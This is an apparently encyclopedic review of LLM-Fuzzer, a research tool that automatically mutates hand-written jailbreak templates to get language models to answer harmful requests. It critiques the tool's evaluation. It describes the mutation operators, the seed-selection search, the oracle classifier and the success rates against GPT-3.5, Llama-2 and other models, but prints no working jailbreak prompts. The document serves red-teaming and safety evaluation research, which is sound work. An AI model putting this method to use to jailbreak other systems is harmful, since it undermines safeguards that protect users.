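# LLM-Fuzzer: automated assessment of language models for jailbreaks

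## What is LLM-Fuzzer, and how does it test a model?

LLM-Fuzzer is a program that tests how easily a person can get a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to answer harmful requests. Developers train these models to refuse such requests, but the training is imperfect. An input that gets a model to answer anyway is called a jailbreak.

Many jailbreaks are reusable. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) separate the wording that gets past the safety training from the harmful request. If the wording works with almost any request, people can share it as a jailbreak template, with a slot for the request. From early 2023 until 2024, the public website JailbreakChat collected templates, and logged-in users voted on whether they worked. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from forums, chat servers and websites.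 Most were ordinary prose, often long, and a common technique was to ask the model to play a character.

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately looking for ways to make it fail. With language models, this has often meant experts writing prompts by hand. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) built LLM-Fuzzer to automate part of that work. They took the idea from fuzzing, a software testing method that goes back to 1990, in which a tester feeds a program many automatically altered inputs and keeps those that reveal something, such as a crash. LLM-Fuzzer starts with hand-written prompt templates, has a language model rewrite them, tries the results on the model under test and keeps the ones that work.

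Jiahao Yu, Zheng Yu and Xinyu Xing of Northwestern University wrote the paper with Xingwei Lin of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Jiahao Yu was one of Xing's doctoral students and, according to Yu's *cv*, was an intern at Ant Group from June to August 2023, working on automated red teaming with Lin as adviser. The group posted a first version as a preprint, *GPTFUZZER* (2023), on 19 September 2023 and last revised it on 27 June 2024. Jiahao Yu, the first author, presented the peer-reviewed paper at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, held in Philadelphia on 14–16 August 2024.

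LLM-Fuzzer's code is public, but the templates it found are available only to researchers. This restriction is mild because anyone can run the code to produce new templates, as stated in the notes to the code.

### Why hand-written templates wear out

Automation is useful because jailbreak templates have to be replaced as models change. Once a developer learns of a template, they can train the next version of the model against it. If a tester then tries the old template and the model refuses, the tester learns only that this template no longer works. Testing whether the new version is safer in general requires new templates, which are slow to write by hand.

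Yu and colleagues illustrate the point with one template that got a harmful answer from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and a refusal from a later one. A single case is weak evidence, and independent measurements show a less consistent pattern. Shen and colleagues tested templates from the most active online communities on three versions of GPT-3.5 and recorded the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test questions on which a template succeeds. The average ASR barely changed between the March 2023 version (0.685) and the June version (0.671), but fell to 0.103 on the November version. The highest ASR for any one template fell from 0.998 on the March version to 0.477 on the November version.

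The effect also differed between models. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tried one well-known template on two models in March and again in June 2023. GPT-4's answer rate dropped from 78% to 31%, while GPT-3.5's went from 100% to 96%. In tests repeated every two weeks, *JailbreakRadar* (2024) found that all but one of the attack methods became less effective on GPT-3.5, while results on GPT-4 were more stable.

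So templates do stop working, though not at every update or on every model at once. This premise is weaker than the LLM-Fuzzer paper's, but it may be a better argument for automation. If nobody can predict which update will disable which template, the tester has to rerun the whole set after each update and have replacements ready. Attackers also change their methods. When Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and didn't retrain it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

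Independent work by Shen and colleagues also suggests that rewriting an old template can make it work again. They noticed that the November version of GPT-3.5 refused even simple arithmetic when the question was placed in a template that no longer worked, and suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against known jailbreaks. When they had a language model paraphrase the templates, the average ASR rose from 0.103 to between 0.36 and 0.38. This is still well below the old level, but it suggests that the templates had failed in large part because of their familiar wording, which LLM-Fuzzer changes.

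### The loop

LLM-Fuzzer starts with a pool of 77 hand-written templates, known in fuzzing as seeds. They come from the 78 jailbreak prompts that Liu, Deng and colleagues took from JailbreakChat for *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023). Yu and colleagues left out anything that did not suit an automatic process, such as a prompt that someone must adapt by hand to each question.

In each round, the program chooses a seed from the pool. It then picks one of five mutation operators at random and has a language model apply it to the seed, which yields a new template. The program inserts a test question into the template's slot and sends the result to the target model. A classifier, called the oracle, labels the response as a jailbreak or not. If it is a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool, where the program can pick it as a seed in a later round. Otherwise, the program discards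 the template. Rounds continue until the run meets a stopping condition or uses up its query budget, the number of times the tester may query the target.

LLM-Fuzzer only needs to send text to a model and read its replies. It doesn't need access to the model's internal numbers, so it can test commercial models as well as ones anybody can download. But this also means it can't track which parts of a program's code an input has reached, a signal many software fuzzers rely on.

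LLM-Fuzzer also needed a new way to mutate its inputs, because ordinary fuzzers use mutations designed for binary or structured data, which would turn a paragraph of English into nonsense. It uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite the text, with settings that mean the same instruction on the same seed can produce different text each time. There are five mutation operators. Generate writes a new template in a similar style with different content, Crossover blends two templates, Expand adds context at the beginning, Shorten condenses the template, and Rephrase rewords every sentence while keeping the meaning.

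A tester can run the loop on one question or on many. With one question, the reward for a new template is 1 or 0, and the run ends at the first success. With many, the program tries each new template on all of them, and the reward is the share of responses that the oracle classes as harmful. The paper's experiments used 100 questions in this mode, so each new template required 100 queries. A template joins the pool if its reward is above zero, so one success in 100 is enough.

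### Choosing the next seed

Because queries are limited, it matters which seed the program rewrites next. Picking at random gives every seed a turn but uses many queries on poor ones. Favouring the seeds that have done best concentrates the effort but fills the pool with descendants of a few seeds. To strike a balance, LLM-Fuzzer uses MCTS-Explore, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which is a standard technique for deciding which branches of a large tree of options to explore further.

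The tree here is a family tree. The original templates hang from a common root, and each successful mutation hangs from the seed that produced it. Every seed has a score:

score = r/n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here r is the total reward credited to the seed, n is the number of times the search has passed through it, and N is the same count for its parent. The first term is the seed's average reward. The second is an exploration term, which is large for seeds that the search has rarely visited. If a parent has 100 visits, a child with 50 of them has an exploration term of about 0.43, and a child with 5 has one of about 1.36. The average reward cannot exceed 1, so a rarely visited seed with no successes can outrank one with a high average reward.

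In the standard version of the search, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the highest-scoring child until it reaches a leaf, a seed with no descendants. It then rewrites the leaf. Yu and colleagues saw two drawbacks. The program never again rewrites a template that worked well enough to have descendants, and it can keep extending one lucky branch while neglecting the rest of the tree.

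To avoid neglecting ancestors, LLM-Fuzzer has a probability p = 0.1 of stopping after each step down the tree and rewriting the seed it has reached. The deeper a leaf is, the more likely the search is to stop before reaching it. On a path to a leaf four steps below the root, the search reaches the leaf about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and otherwise rewrites one of its ancestors.

For the runaway lineages they discount the reward according to depth. A successful template earns

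max(reward − 0.1 × path length, 0.2)

where the path runs from the root to the seed that the program chose to rewrite, and the root itself counts towards the length. Say the program tries a new template on 20 questions and the oracle classes 18 of the responses as harmful. The raw reward is 18/20, or 0.9. If the path length is 3, the discounted reward is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If it is 8, the subtraction leaves 0.1, which is under the floor, so the reward becomes 0.2.

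After a success, the program adds the discounted reward and one visit to every seed on the path. After a failure, it adds only the visit, so the average rewards drop. A deep lineage therefore has to succeed far more often than a shallow one to keep the same score. Its exploration term also shrinks as its visits increase, so a less-visited branch eventually scores higher and the search spreads over more seeds. The floor of 0.2 ensures that a success deep in the tree still earns some reward.

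The discounted reward can fail to separate strong templates from weak ones, though. On a path of length 3, every raw reward from 0.01 to 0.5 becomes 0.2. From length 8 onwards, a template that succeeds on every question gets the same reward as one that succeeds on a single question. This may matter little in practice. LLM-Fuzzer reports fairly stable results when the three settings vary, and worse results with other ways of choosing seeds.

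### Building the oracle

The process above depends on judging whether each response is harmful. People are too slow to judge the thousands of responses it produces. Searching for stock refusal phrases is fast but crude. GPT-4 can judge responses with a suitable prompt, but using it involves fees and request limits. Yu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier, starting from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is cheap to run.

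To get training material they combined the 77 templates with 100 questions, separate from the 100 used to test the fuzzer, and sent all 7,700 prompts to ChatGPT. Four of the researchers labelled the responses by hand, which took about three days, and settled doubtful cases by discussion and a vote. They trained on 80% of the labelled responses and kept 20%, or 1,540, for validation. On that validation set they compared their classifier with four alternatives:

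| Method | Accuracy | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 71.03% | 34.31% | 8.84% | under 1 s |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.59% | 12.66% | 3.31% | 4 min 21 s |
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 87.79% | 87.78% | 12.26% | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 92.01% | 92.47% | 8.24% | 1 h 27 min |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.16% | 94.12% | 2.71% | 37 s |

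RoBERTa is clearly faster than GPT-4, and speed is probably the more important advantage for a fuzzer. Its accuracy advantage is harder to interpret. RoBERTa was trained on labels from the same four people whose labels were used to measure accuracy, whereas GPT-4 was given only a written instruction. Some of the four-point gap may therefore come from RoBERTa matching how those people label borderline cases.

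A larger problem is that the same 77 templates appear in both the training and validation data. LLM-Fuzzer sensibly splits the data by question, so the validation result does show that the classifier copes with new questions, but it doesn't test the classifier on new templates. This matters because a template shapes the response (a model that plays along with a scene will answer in the style of that scene), and the fuzzer's purpose is to produce new templates. The 96.16% therefore comes from an easier task than the one the oracle performs during a run. All the labelled responses also came from ChatGPT, while the fuzzer has to judge responses from other models too.

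In the notes to their code, Yu and colleagues concede that they may have mislabelled some responses, partly because reading so much toxic text was stressful. They add that the classifier generally works on other questions but does poorly on some of them and in other languages.

False alarms are the most worrying errors, because the program keeps whatever the oracle labels a jailbreak. A rate of 2.71% is about one in every 37 responses that are not jailbreaks. A run on a single question stops at the first positive result and could make up to 500 queries in the experiments. If false alarms occurred at random at that rate, nearly every such run would end in an apparent success, even against a model that was never jailbroken. They are presumably not random, since flat refusals are easy to recognise. Mistakes are more likely to cluster among responses that adopt the role in the template but leave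 out the harmful content, and role-play templates are likely to produce many of these. Yu and colleagues list misclassification as a limitation that could misguide the fuzzing, and suggest combining several models as judges.

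## What changed between the GPTFuzzer preprint and the USENIX paper?

The method hardly changed. In both versions, Yu and colleagues run the same loop with the same 77 seeds and five mutation operators, and use GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting. The USENIX paper drops two terms from the formula for scoring seeds: a weighting constant and a "+1" that kept the score finite for seeds the search had never visited. The oracle's validation figures are identical, and of the other judges tested, only OpenAI's moderation service has different figures.

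Most of the evaluation is new, though. Yu and colleagues last revised the preprint seven weeks before the conference but left its older experiments in place. The success rates reported for GPTFuzzer and LLM-Fuzzer therefore come from different tests of nearly the same program.

The table below gives the ASR of the best single template and the ensemble attack success rate (EASR), which is the share of questions on which at least one of a small set of templates, here the best five, succeeds. EASR is called top-5 ASR in the preprint. Llama-2-7B is a small open model from Meta with extensive safety training.

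| | Preprint | USENIX paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 version tested | June 2023 | January 2024 |
| Test questions | 100 from public datasets | 100 that no seed could break on either main target |
| Seeds on Llama-2-7B (ASR / EASR) | 20% / 47% | 0% / 0% |
| New templates on Llama-2-7B (ASR / EASR) | 60% / 87% | 57.82% / 85.02% |
| Repeated runs | none reported | five, with standard deviations |
| Rival ways of choosing seeds | random, round-robin, UCB | the same, plus standard tree search |
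| Test of mutation operators | one at a time | all but one |
| Hand-written templates as a rival in the transfer test | yes | no |
| Stated limitations | four | one |

### The new question set

For the preprint, Yu and colleagues first tested the 77 hand-written templates on their own. On ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5), at least one template worked on each of the 100 questions. The best single template worked on 99, and an average of 22 templates worked on each question. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, was weaker still, with an average of 57 templates working on each question. Llama-2-7B was much more resistant. At least one template worked on 54 of the questions, but 47 of the templates worked on none.

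These results left a fuzzer little room for improvement against ChatGPT, so the preprint's main tests were on Llama-2-7B. In the single-question mode, the researchers allowed up to 500 queries for each of the 46 questions that no seed had broken. With all 77 seeds, the program broke 43 of these questions, using 178 queries on average. With only the five best seeds, it broke all 46 and averaged about 22 queries. In the many-question mode, it had 50,000 queries, enough to try 500 new templates on all 100 questions. The best new template broke 60% of the questions, and the best five together broke 87%.

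For the USENIX paper, Yu and colleagues kept sampling questions until they had 100 for which none of the 77 seed templates could jailbreak Llama-2-7B or the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. They wanted to show that the fuzzer depends little on its seeds and to avoid crediting it for templates that already worked. The second aim is reasonable, because if the seeds already work on a question, the success of a template derived from them proves very little.

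But the seeds now score 0% by construction, because the researchers chose questions on which the seeds had failed. The score therefore doesn't measure how well hand-written templates work on harmful questions in general. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as "substantial increases from an initial 0%".

Llama-2-7B shows how much this affects a before-and-after comparison. In the preprint, the rate for five templates rose from 47% to 87%, a gain of 40 points. In the USENIX paper, the final rate is about the same, but the apparent gain is 85 points because the starting rate is much lower. For this model at least, the preprint's comparison is the better measure of how much the fuzzer adds to a collection of existing templates.

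The comparison is also uneven in the number of attempts. If the researchers tried each seed once, they selected questions that had resisted 77 attempts, whereas the fuzzer could make up to 500 on each. When a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, some questions will resist 77 attempts by chance. A fairer baseline would give the unaltered seeds as many queries as the fuzzer. It would also help to know how many questions the researchers rejected, since that would show how often the old templates still work on the newer GPT-3.5.

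The new set also doesn't show that the fuzzer can work with poor seeds, because a seed that fails on these 100 questions may do well on others. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues tested this more directly by starting the fuzzer from only the 47 seeds that had not jailbroken Llama-2-7B on any question. It broke 21 of the 46 resistant questions, compared with 43 with the full pool, and used about twice as many queries per question. So seeds that had worked on other questions helped considerably with the resistant ones, and the USENIX experiments keep all of those seeds in the pool. The USENIX paper lists the initial seed pool as a factor to investigate but has no experiment that varies it.

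The USENIX paper clearly improves on the preprint by using separate sets of questions to train the oracle and to test the fuzzer. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues trained the oracle on responses to the same 100 questions they later used to test the fuzzer. The oracle's validation figures are identical in both papers, which suggests that the team kept the old oracle and changed only the questions they fuzzed.

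### Where "over 90%" came from

In the preprint's abstract, Yu and colleagues claim success rates of over 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2, "even with suboptimal initial seed templates". They obtained these rates in the many-question mode, starting from seeds that had failed on every question.

On ChatGPT, only three seeds met that description, and from them the fuzzer produced a single template that succeeded on all 100 questions. On Llama-2-7B, the claim rests on a combined rate of 93% for five templates; the best single template reached 53%. With the full pool of seeds, which is the standard setting, the combined rate was 87%, below the claimed 90%. On Vicuna-7B, the experiment started from one failed seed and reached about 40% with the best template and a little over 65% with five. The abstract names Vicuna, but the 90% claim does not cover it.

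Oddly, the failed seeds did better than the full pool on the five-template measure (93% against 87%). Yu and colleagues suggest that 50,000 queries are enough for weak seeds to catch up, which could explain a tie but not a six-point lead. Chance is a more likely explanation, because these appear to be single runs. When the researchers later ran the USENIX version five times on Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation of this measure was 3.57 points, so two single runs can easily differ by six.

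Yu and colleagues give no success rate in the USENIX abstract. They claim "significantly increased effectiveness and transferability" and conclude that many models have severe jailbreak problems. In the introduction, they extend that conclusion to all existing open-source and commercial models, although they tested only 15.

### Choosing seeds: a better comparison

Besides repeated runs, Yu and colleagues added counts of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill, so readers can work out the cost of each success. They also added newer targets, including Google's Gemini 1.0 and its small open Gemma models. New results on Llama-2-7B are stable across a range of values for the three MCTS-Explore settings: a depth discount from 0.1 to 0.5, a minimum reward from 0 to 0.5 and a stopping probability from 0.1 to 0.3.

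These ranges exclude zero for the discount and the stopping probability, the values that would switch off the two modifications. The added comparison with standard Monte Carlo tree search is therefore more informative. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues compared MCTS-Explore with three simpler methods: picking seeds at random, taking them in turn (round-robin), and UCB, which balances average reward against exploration much as the tree search does, but without a tree. They did not compare it with the standard tree search it modifies, so there was no way to tell whether the modifications helped.

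Random and round-robin selection did badly on Llama-2-7B in both versions, and the results changed little. The best template from random selection reached 37% in the preprint and 34.32% in the USENIX paper. The corresponding figures were 29% and 29.15% for round-robin, 55% and 53.84% for UCB, and 60% and 57.82% for MCTS-Explore. Standard tree search reached 50.18%, so the two modifications in MCTS-Explore together added nearly 8 points.

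Standard tree search did worse than UCB, but the modified version beat UCB by 4 points for the best template and 3.3 for the best five. These leads are about the size of the standard deviation between runs of the full program (2.99 and 3.57 points), and Yu and colleagues give no standard deviations for the alternatives. Averaging over five runs makes the comparison more reliable than a single run would, but leads this small are weak evidence at best that the modified search is better. Using past results to choose seeds clearly helps, and the tree may add a little more.

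### Are all five operators necessary?

An ablation experiment removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. The preprint and the USENIX paper report different ablations of the mutation operators, and these support different conclusions.

In the preprint, Yu and colleagues ran the fuzzer on Llama-2-7B with one operator at a time. Crossover did best at 47%, followed by Expand at 39%, Generate at 37%, Rephrase at 32% and Shorten at 23%. With all five, the fuzzer reached 60%. The researchers concluded that the program needs all of them, but the results support only the weaker claim that no single operator is enough. Two or three together might have done as well as five.

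In the USENIX paper, Yu and colleagues removed each of the five operators in turn. The best template reached 57.82% with all five, and between 51.42% (without Expand) and 55.64% (without Rephrase) with one removed. The largest drop was therefore 6.4 points, and the smallest, 2.2 points, was less than the standard deviation between runs.

The results fit together because the program still makes as many new templates when an operator is missing, with the remaining operators taking over its share. If an operator could do something the others couldn't, removing it would cause a large drop. The small drops mean that the others can nearly always find equally good templates, so each operator is largely replaceable. Shorten is the clearest example, since it reached only 23% alone and leaving it out lowered the result by 2.5 points. A tester who wanted a simpler program could probably drop Shorten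 or Rephrase with little effect. Neither version tests sets of two or three operators, so it is unclear how many could be dropped.

Crossover and Expand contribute most in both designs. Each also accounted for about a quarter of the templates in a count that appears only in the preprint. Yu and colleagues guess in the preprint that models with safety training may be more vulnerable to long templates, but they did not test this.

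### What the authors dropped

The most significant omission is in the transfer test, which checks whether templates work on models they weren't developed on. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues developed templates on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together and tried the best five on 100 new questions. For more than 90% of the questions, at least one of the five worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. The figure was about 80% for the largest Llama-2 model and just over 60% for GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

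One baseline in that test used the five best hand-written templates without fuzzing. It came second on the commercial models, ahead of GCG, a method that uses a model's internal numbers to search for text that jailbreaks it. Yu and colleagues took this as support for starting from human-written templates. It also means that the fuzzer is best judged by how much it improves on a good existing collection.

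The USENIX transfer test can't be used to answer that question because it no longer includes the hand-written templates. Those templates could have scored above zero, since Yu and colleagues don't mention filtering the 100 additional questions used for transfer. The most similar method still in the test is Masterkey, which uses a language model to rewrite hand-written templates without feedback from the target. In the preprint, its results closely tracked those of the hand-written templates, so it may serve as a rough substitute for them.

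Three of the preprint's four stated limitations also disappeared. Yu and colleagues had conceded that:

- new templates tend to share expressions and structure with the human-written seeds, which makes it hard to discover new kinds of attack;
- the program leaves the harmful question itself unchanged, so a simple keyword filter might catch it;
- the program needs many queries, and a provider might block a tester who sends them too quickly.

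LLM-Fuzzer repeats only one of the preprint's four stated limitations, the oracle's mistakes. The new experiments don't remove the other three. The program still starts from the same 77 templates and inserts the question word for word, and the transfer test now uses 150,000 queries instead of 80,000.

The USENIX paper also omits the definition of a jailbreak. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues sorted responses into four kinds: outright refusals, responses that play the assigned role but withhold the harmful content, responses that give the content with a warning, and responses that give it without one. They counted the last two as jailbreaks. In the USENIX paper, they explain more about who labelled the responses and how disagreements were settled, but a reader needs both papers to know what the oracle was trained to detect.

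Some of the dropped material would have strengthened the paper. The USENIX version has only the single example to show that templates become less effective as models are updated. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues tested all 77 templates on two versions of GPT-3.5. The average number that worked on a question fell from 52 on the March 2023 version to 22 on the June version, and the success rates of seven templates fell by more than 90 percentage points. This is much better evidence, although on both versions each question still had at least one template that worked.

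### Disclosure and release

In the preprint, Yu and colleagues argued that publication does little harm because their findings added little to what an attacker could already do with potent hand-written templates. They also noted that their techniques were simple and that earlier work had hinted at them.

Neither point appears in the USENIX paper. Yu and colleagues do not explain why, but the argument about hand-written templates would fit badly with the new evaluation. The main tests use only questions on which those templates failed, so each success is evidence that the fuzzer adds something. They still make the case for transparency, acknowledging the risk but believing that developers need the findings to test and improve their models.

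The precautions are the same in both versions. The researchers put a content warning in the abstract and informed the companies behind the commercial models before publishing. They consulted their university's ethics board, which replied that the study did not need its approval because it involved no human subjects. A researcher needs a verified educational email address to get the withheld templates.

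Yu and colleagues published the seeds, test questions, labelled responses and trained oracle along with the code, according to their notes on it. The USENIX paper discloses slightly less than the preprint. It prints the mutation instruction for only one of the five operators and omits an example of a generated template that had worked on four commercial models.

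## Do the results show that jailbreak assessment can be scaled?

The results only partly show that jailbreak assessment can be scaled. Scaling could mean less human labour per test, a low cost for each model, or a wider range of attacks. Yu and colleagues give strong evidence of reduced labour and fairly good evidence of low cost, at least for the models of early 2024. Their evidence of a wider range of attacks is weak, which limits what a tester can conclude when the fuzzer finds nothing.

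### Human labour

LLM-Fuzzer saves people a great deal of reading. The researchers who labelled the oracle's training data each got through roughly 640 responses a day. At that pace, one person would need about 78 days to read the 50,000 responses from a single run in the many-question mode. The oracle would need about 20 minutes at the speed it reached on the validation set. The program also writes its own templates, although people had to write the 77 it starts from.

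Each new model still requires some human work, because someone has to check that the oracle still judges correctly. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teaming experts hand-labelled 600 jailbreak attempts to check an automated judge on newer models. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. Its false-alarm rate was 4.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% on every other model. At the LLM-Fuzzer team's pace, one person can label 600 responses in about a day, so automation still avoids most of the manual work.

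### Queries and cost

In Experiment I, Yu and colleagues gave the fuzzer up to 500 queries for each of the 100 questions on which every seed had failed. In Experiment II, they gave it 50,000 queries to find templates that work on many of those questions. The figures are averages over five runs.

| | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment I: questions broken, out of 100 | 96.85 | 90.00 |
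| Average queries per question | 225 | 345 |
| Average tokens per success | 64,010 | 82,730 |
| Average cost per success | $0.048 | $0.062 |
| Experiment II: best template (ASR) | 89.20% | 57.82% |
| Best five templates (EASR) | 93.14% | 85.02% |

By these figures, testing GPT-3.5 on all 100 questions costs about $5, including the failed searches. The true cost may be higher. Both prices work out at $0.75 per million tokens, even though testers can run Llama-2-7B on their own hardware. The token counts also look low, at about 280 per query on GPT-3.5. If they covered both the rewriting and the target's reply, templates could average fewer than 100 tokens, or about 70 words, but many are much longer. Still, even if the real cost were ten times as high, a success would be cheap at about 50 cents.

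The count of broken questions in each run is a whole number, so the mean of five runs must be a multiple of 0.2. The 96.85 in Experiment I is not a multiple of 0.2, and neither are three of the four percentages in Experiment II. Yu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear how they calculated the averages, but it is too small to affect the conclusions.

The query counts are harder to explain. A single-question run stops at its first success, so its template pool never grows. Unless the team carried templates over from one question to the next, which they don't mention, every template in Experiment I is a single rewriting of a hand-written seed. The chance of success should then stay roughly constant during a run. At a constant chance, breaking 90% of the questions within 500 queries would take fewer than 200 queries on average, but the reported average is 345. Either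 the successes came late in the runs, or the count includes something besides queries to the target.

Experiment I may therefore measure the effect of repeated attempts as much as that of clever searching, and repeated attempts alone can achieve a lot. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft sent 160 supposedly harmful questions to Llama-2-7B without any template, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the replies very random. Their judge flagged at least one reply as harmful for 83% of the questions. This figure isn't directly comparable with LLM-Fuzzer's 90%, because the questions and the judge were different, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the questions were not really harmful. But it shows why the fuzzer needs a baseline with the same number of attempts, which Experiment I lacks.

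Experiment II is a better test of the search, because the program can build on its successes. Yu and colleagues write that the fuzzer performed 50,000 mutations, but this is a mistake, because the budget allows only 500 at 100 queries per template. The lower number makes the result more impressive, since the fuzzer needed only 500 attempts to find a template that works on 89% of the questions.

However, the scores for the best templates are probably somewhat too high. The team chose the best of about 500 templates by their results on the same 100 questions used for the reported score, so some of the winners' lead will be luck. They give no cost for this experiment, but at Experiment I's average cost per query, a run on GPT-3.5 would cost about $11.

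### Reusing templates on other models

Experiment III avoids the selection problem by testing the winning templates on 100 new questions. The team first ran the fuzzer on GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together, rewarding a template only if it succeeded at least once on each model. Each template took 300 queries, so the budget of 150,000 again allowed 500 templates. The team then tried the best templates on twelve other models.

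The best five templates together succeeded on more than 80% of the questions for seven of the twelve models: Vicuna-13B, Baichuan-13B, ChatGLM2-6B, the two larger Llama-2 models, Claude 1.2 and PaLM 2. The best single template succeeded on more than 40% for eight models. The weakest result was on Gemini 1.0, which was then very new. Yu and colleagues suggest that Google had red-teamed it extensively.

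Transfer saves the most queries. Trying five ready-made templates on 100 questions takes 500 queries, a hundredth of the budget for a full search. But transfer is least reliable on a new model with strong safeguards, which is where a tester most needs the saving and has to run a new search instead.

These 2024 results are for models that have since been superseded. OpenAI shut off the GPT-4 version used in the transfer test in March 2026, according to a forum post in *Deprecation notice*, and Microsoft's *model retirements* page listed the GPT-3.5 version for retirement in November 2025. The low costs may not carry over to newer models. In *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025), the older GPTFuzzer code jailbroke GPT-3.5 on every question but GPT-4o on only 28% of them with the same budget.

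Access may be a bigger constraint than money. The preprint's warning that providers might block heavy users was realistic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) left out commercial models partly because sending harmful queries often got accounts suspended. A developer testing its own model doesn't have this problem, but an outside tester may need the provider's permission.

### When the oracle is wrong

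Unlike in an ordinary benchmark, a mistaken label in LLM-Fuzzer affects what the program tries next as well as a score. Suppose a new template fails on all 100 questions in Experiment II. If the oracle wrongly flagged 2.71% of such responses at random, there would be a 94% chance of at least one false alarm. That would add the template to the pool and reward the seeds it came from. If the mistakes were instead concentrated in certain kinds of template, the search would favour those kinds.

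The same oracle also supplies the final scores, so its mistakes can't be detected from them. Yu and colleagues do not report checking the winning templates' responses by hand, a safeguard that would have taken little effort.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges, not including LLM-Fuzzer's, with human labels on responses to several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. This was a hard test because the sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged, but those are the responses that a fuzzer counts as successes. In one comparison, an attack that tries many variations had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each question, whereas Experiment I stops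 at one.

Errors also make it risky to rank models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful responses half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both can report 60% for one and 46% for the other if it tends to raise false alarms on the first and miss jailbreaks on the second. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found a real case in which the choice of judge and cutoff changed which model looked more robust. LLM-Fuzzer's oracle was trained only on ChatGPT's responses, so differences between the twelve models in Experiment III may partly reflect how accurately it classifies each model's responses. The large gaps between attack methods on the same model are more trustworthy, though the judge's error rate can also vary by method.

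### How much did the search cover?

In the preprint, Yu and colleagues argued that an automated system can explore a broader range of weaknesses than people can. LLM-Fuzzer produces more templates than a person would, but 500 templates derived from the same seeds could all exploit the same weakness.

The USENIX paper's evidence on diversity is a set of family trees tracing templates back to their seeds. The trees are useful for showing that MCTS-Explore draws on the seeds more evenly than UCB or standard tree search does, but they don't measure how the templates differ. A search could draw equally on all 77 seeds and still miss every kind of attack absent from them.

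Many software fuzzers partly solve this problem by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's code that the inputs have reached. They can keep an input that reaches new code, even if it doesn't cause a crash, and build on it later. Low coverage is also a sign that much of the program remains untested. LLM-Fuzzer, by contrast, doesn't keep attempts that nearly succeed, and after a failed search the tester knows only that those attempts didn't work.

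Even in software, coverage doesn't prove that a program is safe. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) stresses that fuzzing can find vulnerabilities but can't show that there are none. He proposes estimating the remaining risk with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed from those they have seen. If a fuzzer has tried n inputs without finding an error, and f of the program's behaviours have appeared exactly once, then f/n is an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose an error. With 10,000 inputs and five such behaviours, the bound is 0.05%.

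To use this method on a language model, a tester would need a way to sort the model's behaviours into distinct kinds, but LLM-Fuzzer records only whether a response is a jailbreak. Böhme adds that any such guarantee covers only failures the oracle can recognise. Others doubt that the ecological method works even for software. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) points out that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. Telling whether two jailbreak templates exploit the same weakness looks at least as hard.

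In their conference slides, Yu and colleagues list a coverage-guided fuzzer as future work. The obvious substitute for code coverage is neuron coverage, which measures how much of a model's network the inputs activate. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of neuron coverage on language models and found them fairly good at measuring how varied a set of inputs is, but poor at finding errors. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, and using coverage to guide the search produced less than 5% more successful attacks.

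A narrower measure may work better. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of harmful prompts to identify patterns of internal activity related to safety, then measures how many of those patterns a test set activates. In its experiments, effective jailbreaks raised the score, while duplicates and harmless prompts did not. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which developers have for their own models and outsiders testing a commercial model don't. LLM-Fuzzer's text-only approach is most useful to those outsiders.

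### What a failed search means

Even without a coverage measure, a tester could learn something from a failed search by knowing how often the fuzzer breaks safe and unsafe models. Kaur (2026) sets out the calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a search breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely if the model is safe (90% against 10%). But if the search instead breaks 85% of the safe models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely (15% against 10%) and is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

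The published results are not enough to do this calculation for LLM-Fuzzer. It jailbroke both of its main targets on at least 90% of the questions, and the experiments include no model that independent evidence shows to be acceptably safe. Using many queries doesn't solve this problem. Kaur argues that a search in which each attempt depends on earlier ones counts as one trial, however many queries it uses. By that standard, a run of 50,000 queries that finds no jailbreak is a single piece of evidence. Repeating the run from scratch adds more evidence. Yu and colleagues did five runs, but all five started from the same seeds and so shared the same blind spots.

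A successful search is much easier to interpret than an unsuccessful one. If a person reads the response and confirms that it is harmful, the tester has shown that the model can fail, regardless of the search's coverage or the oracle's error rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

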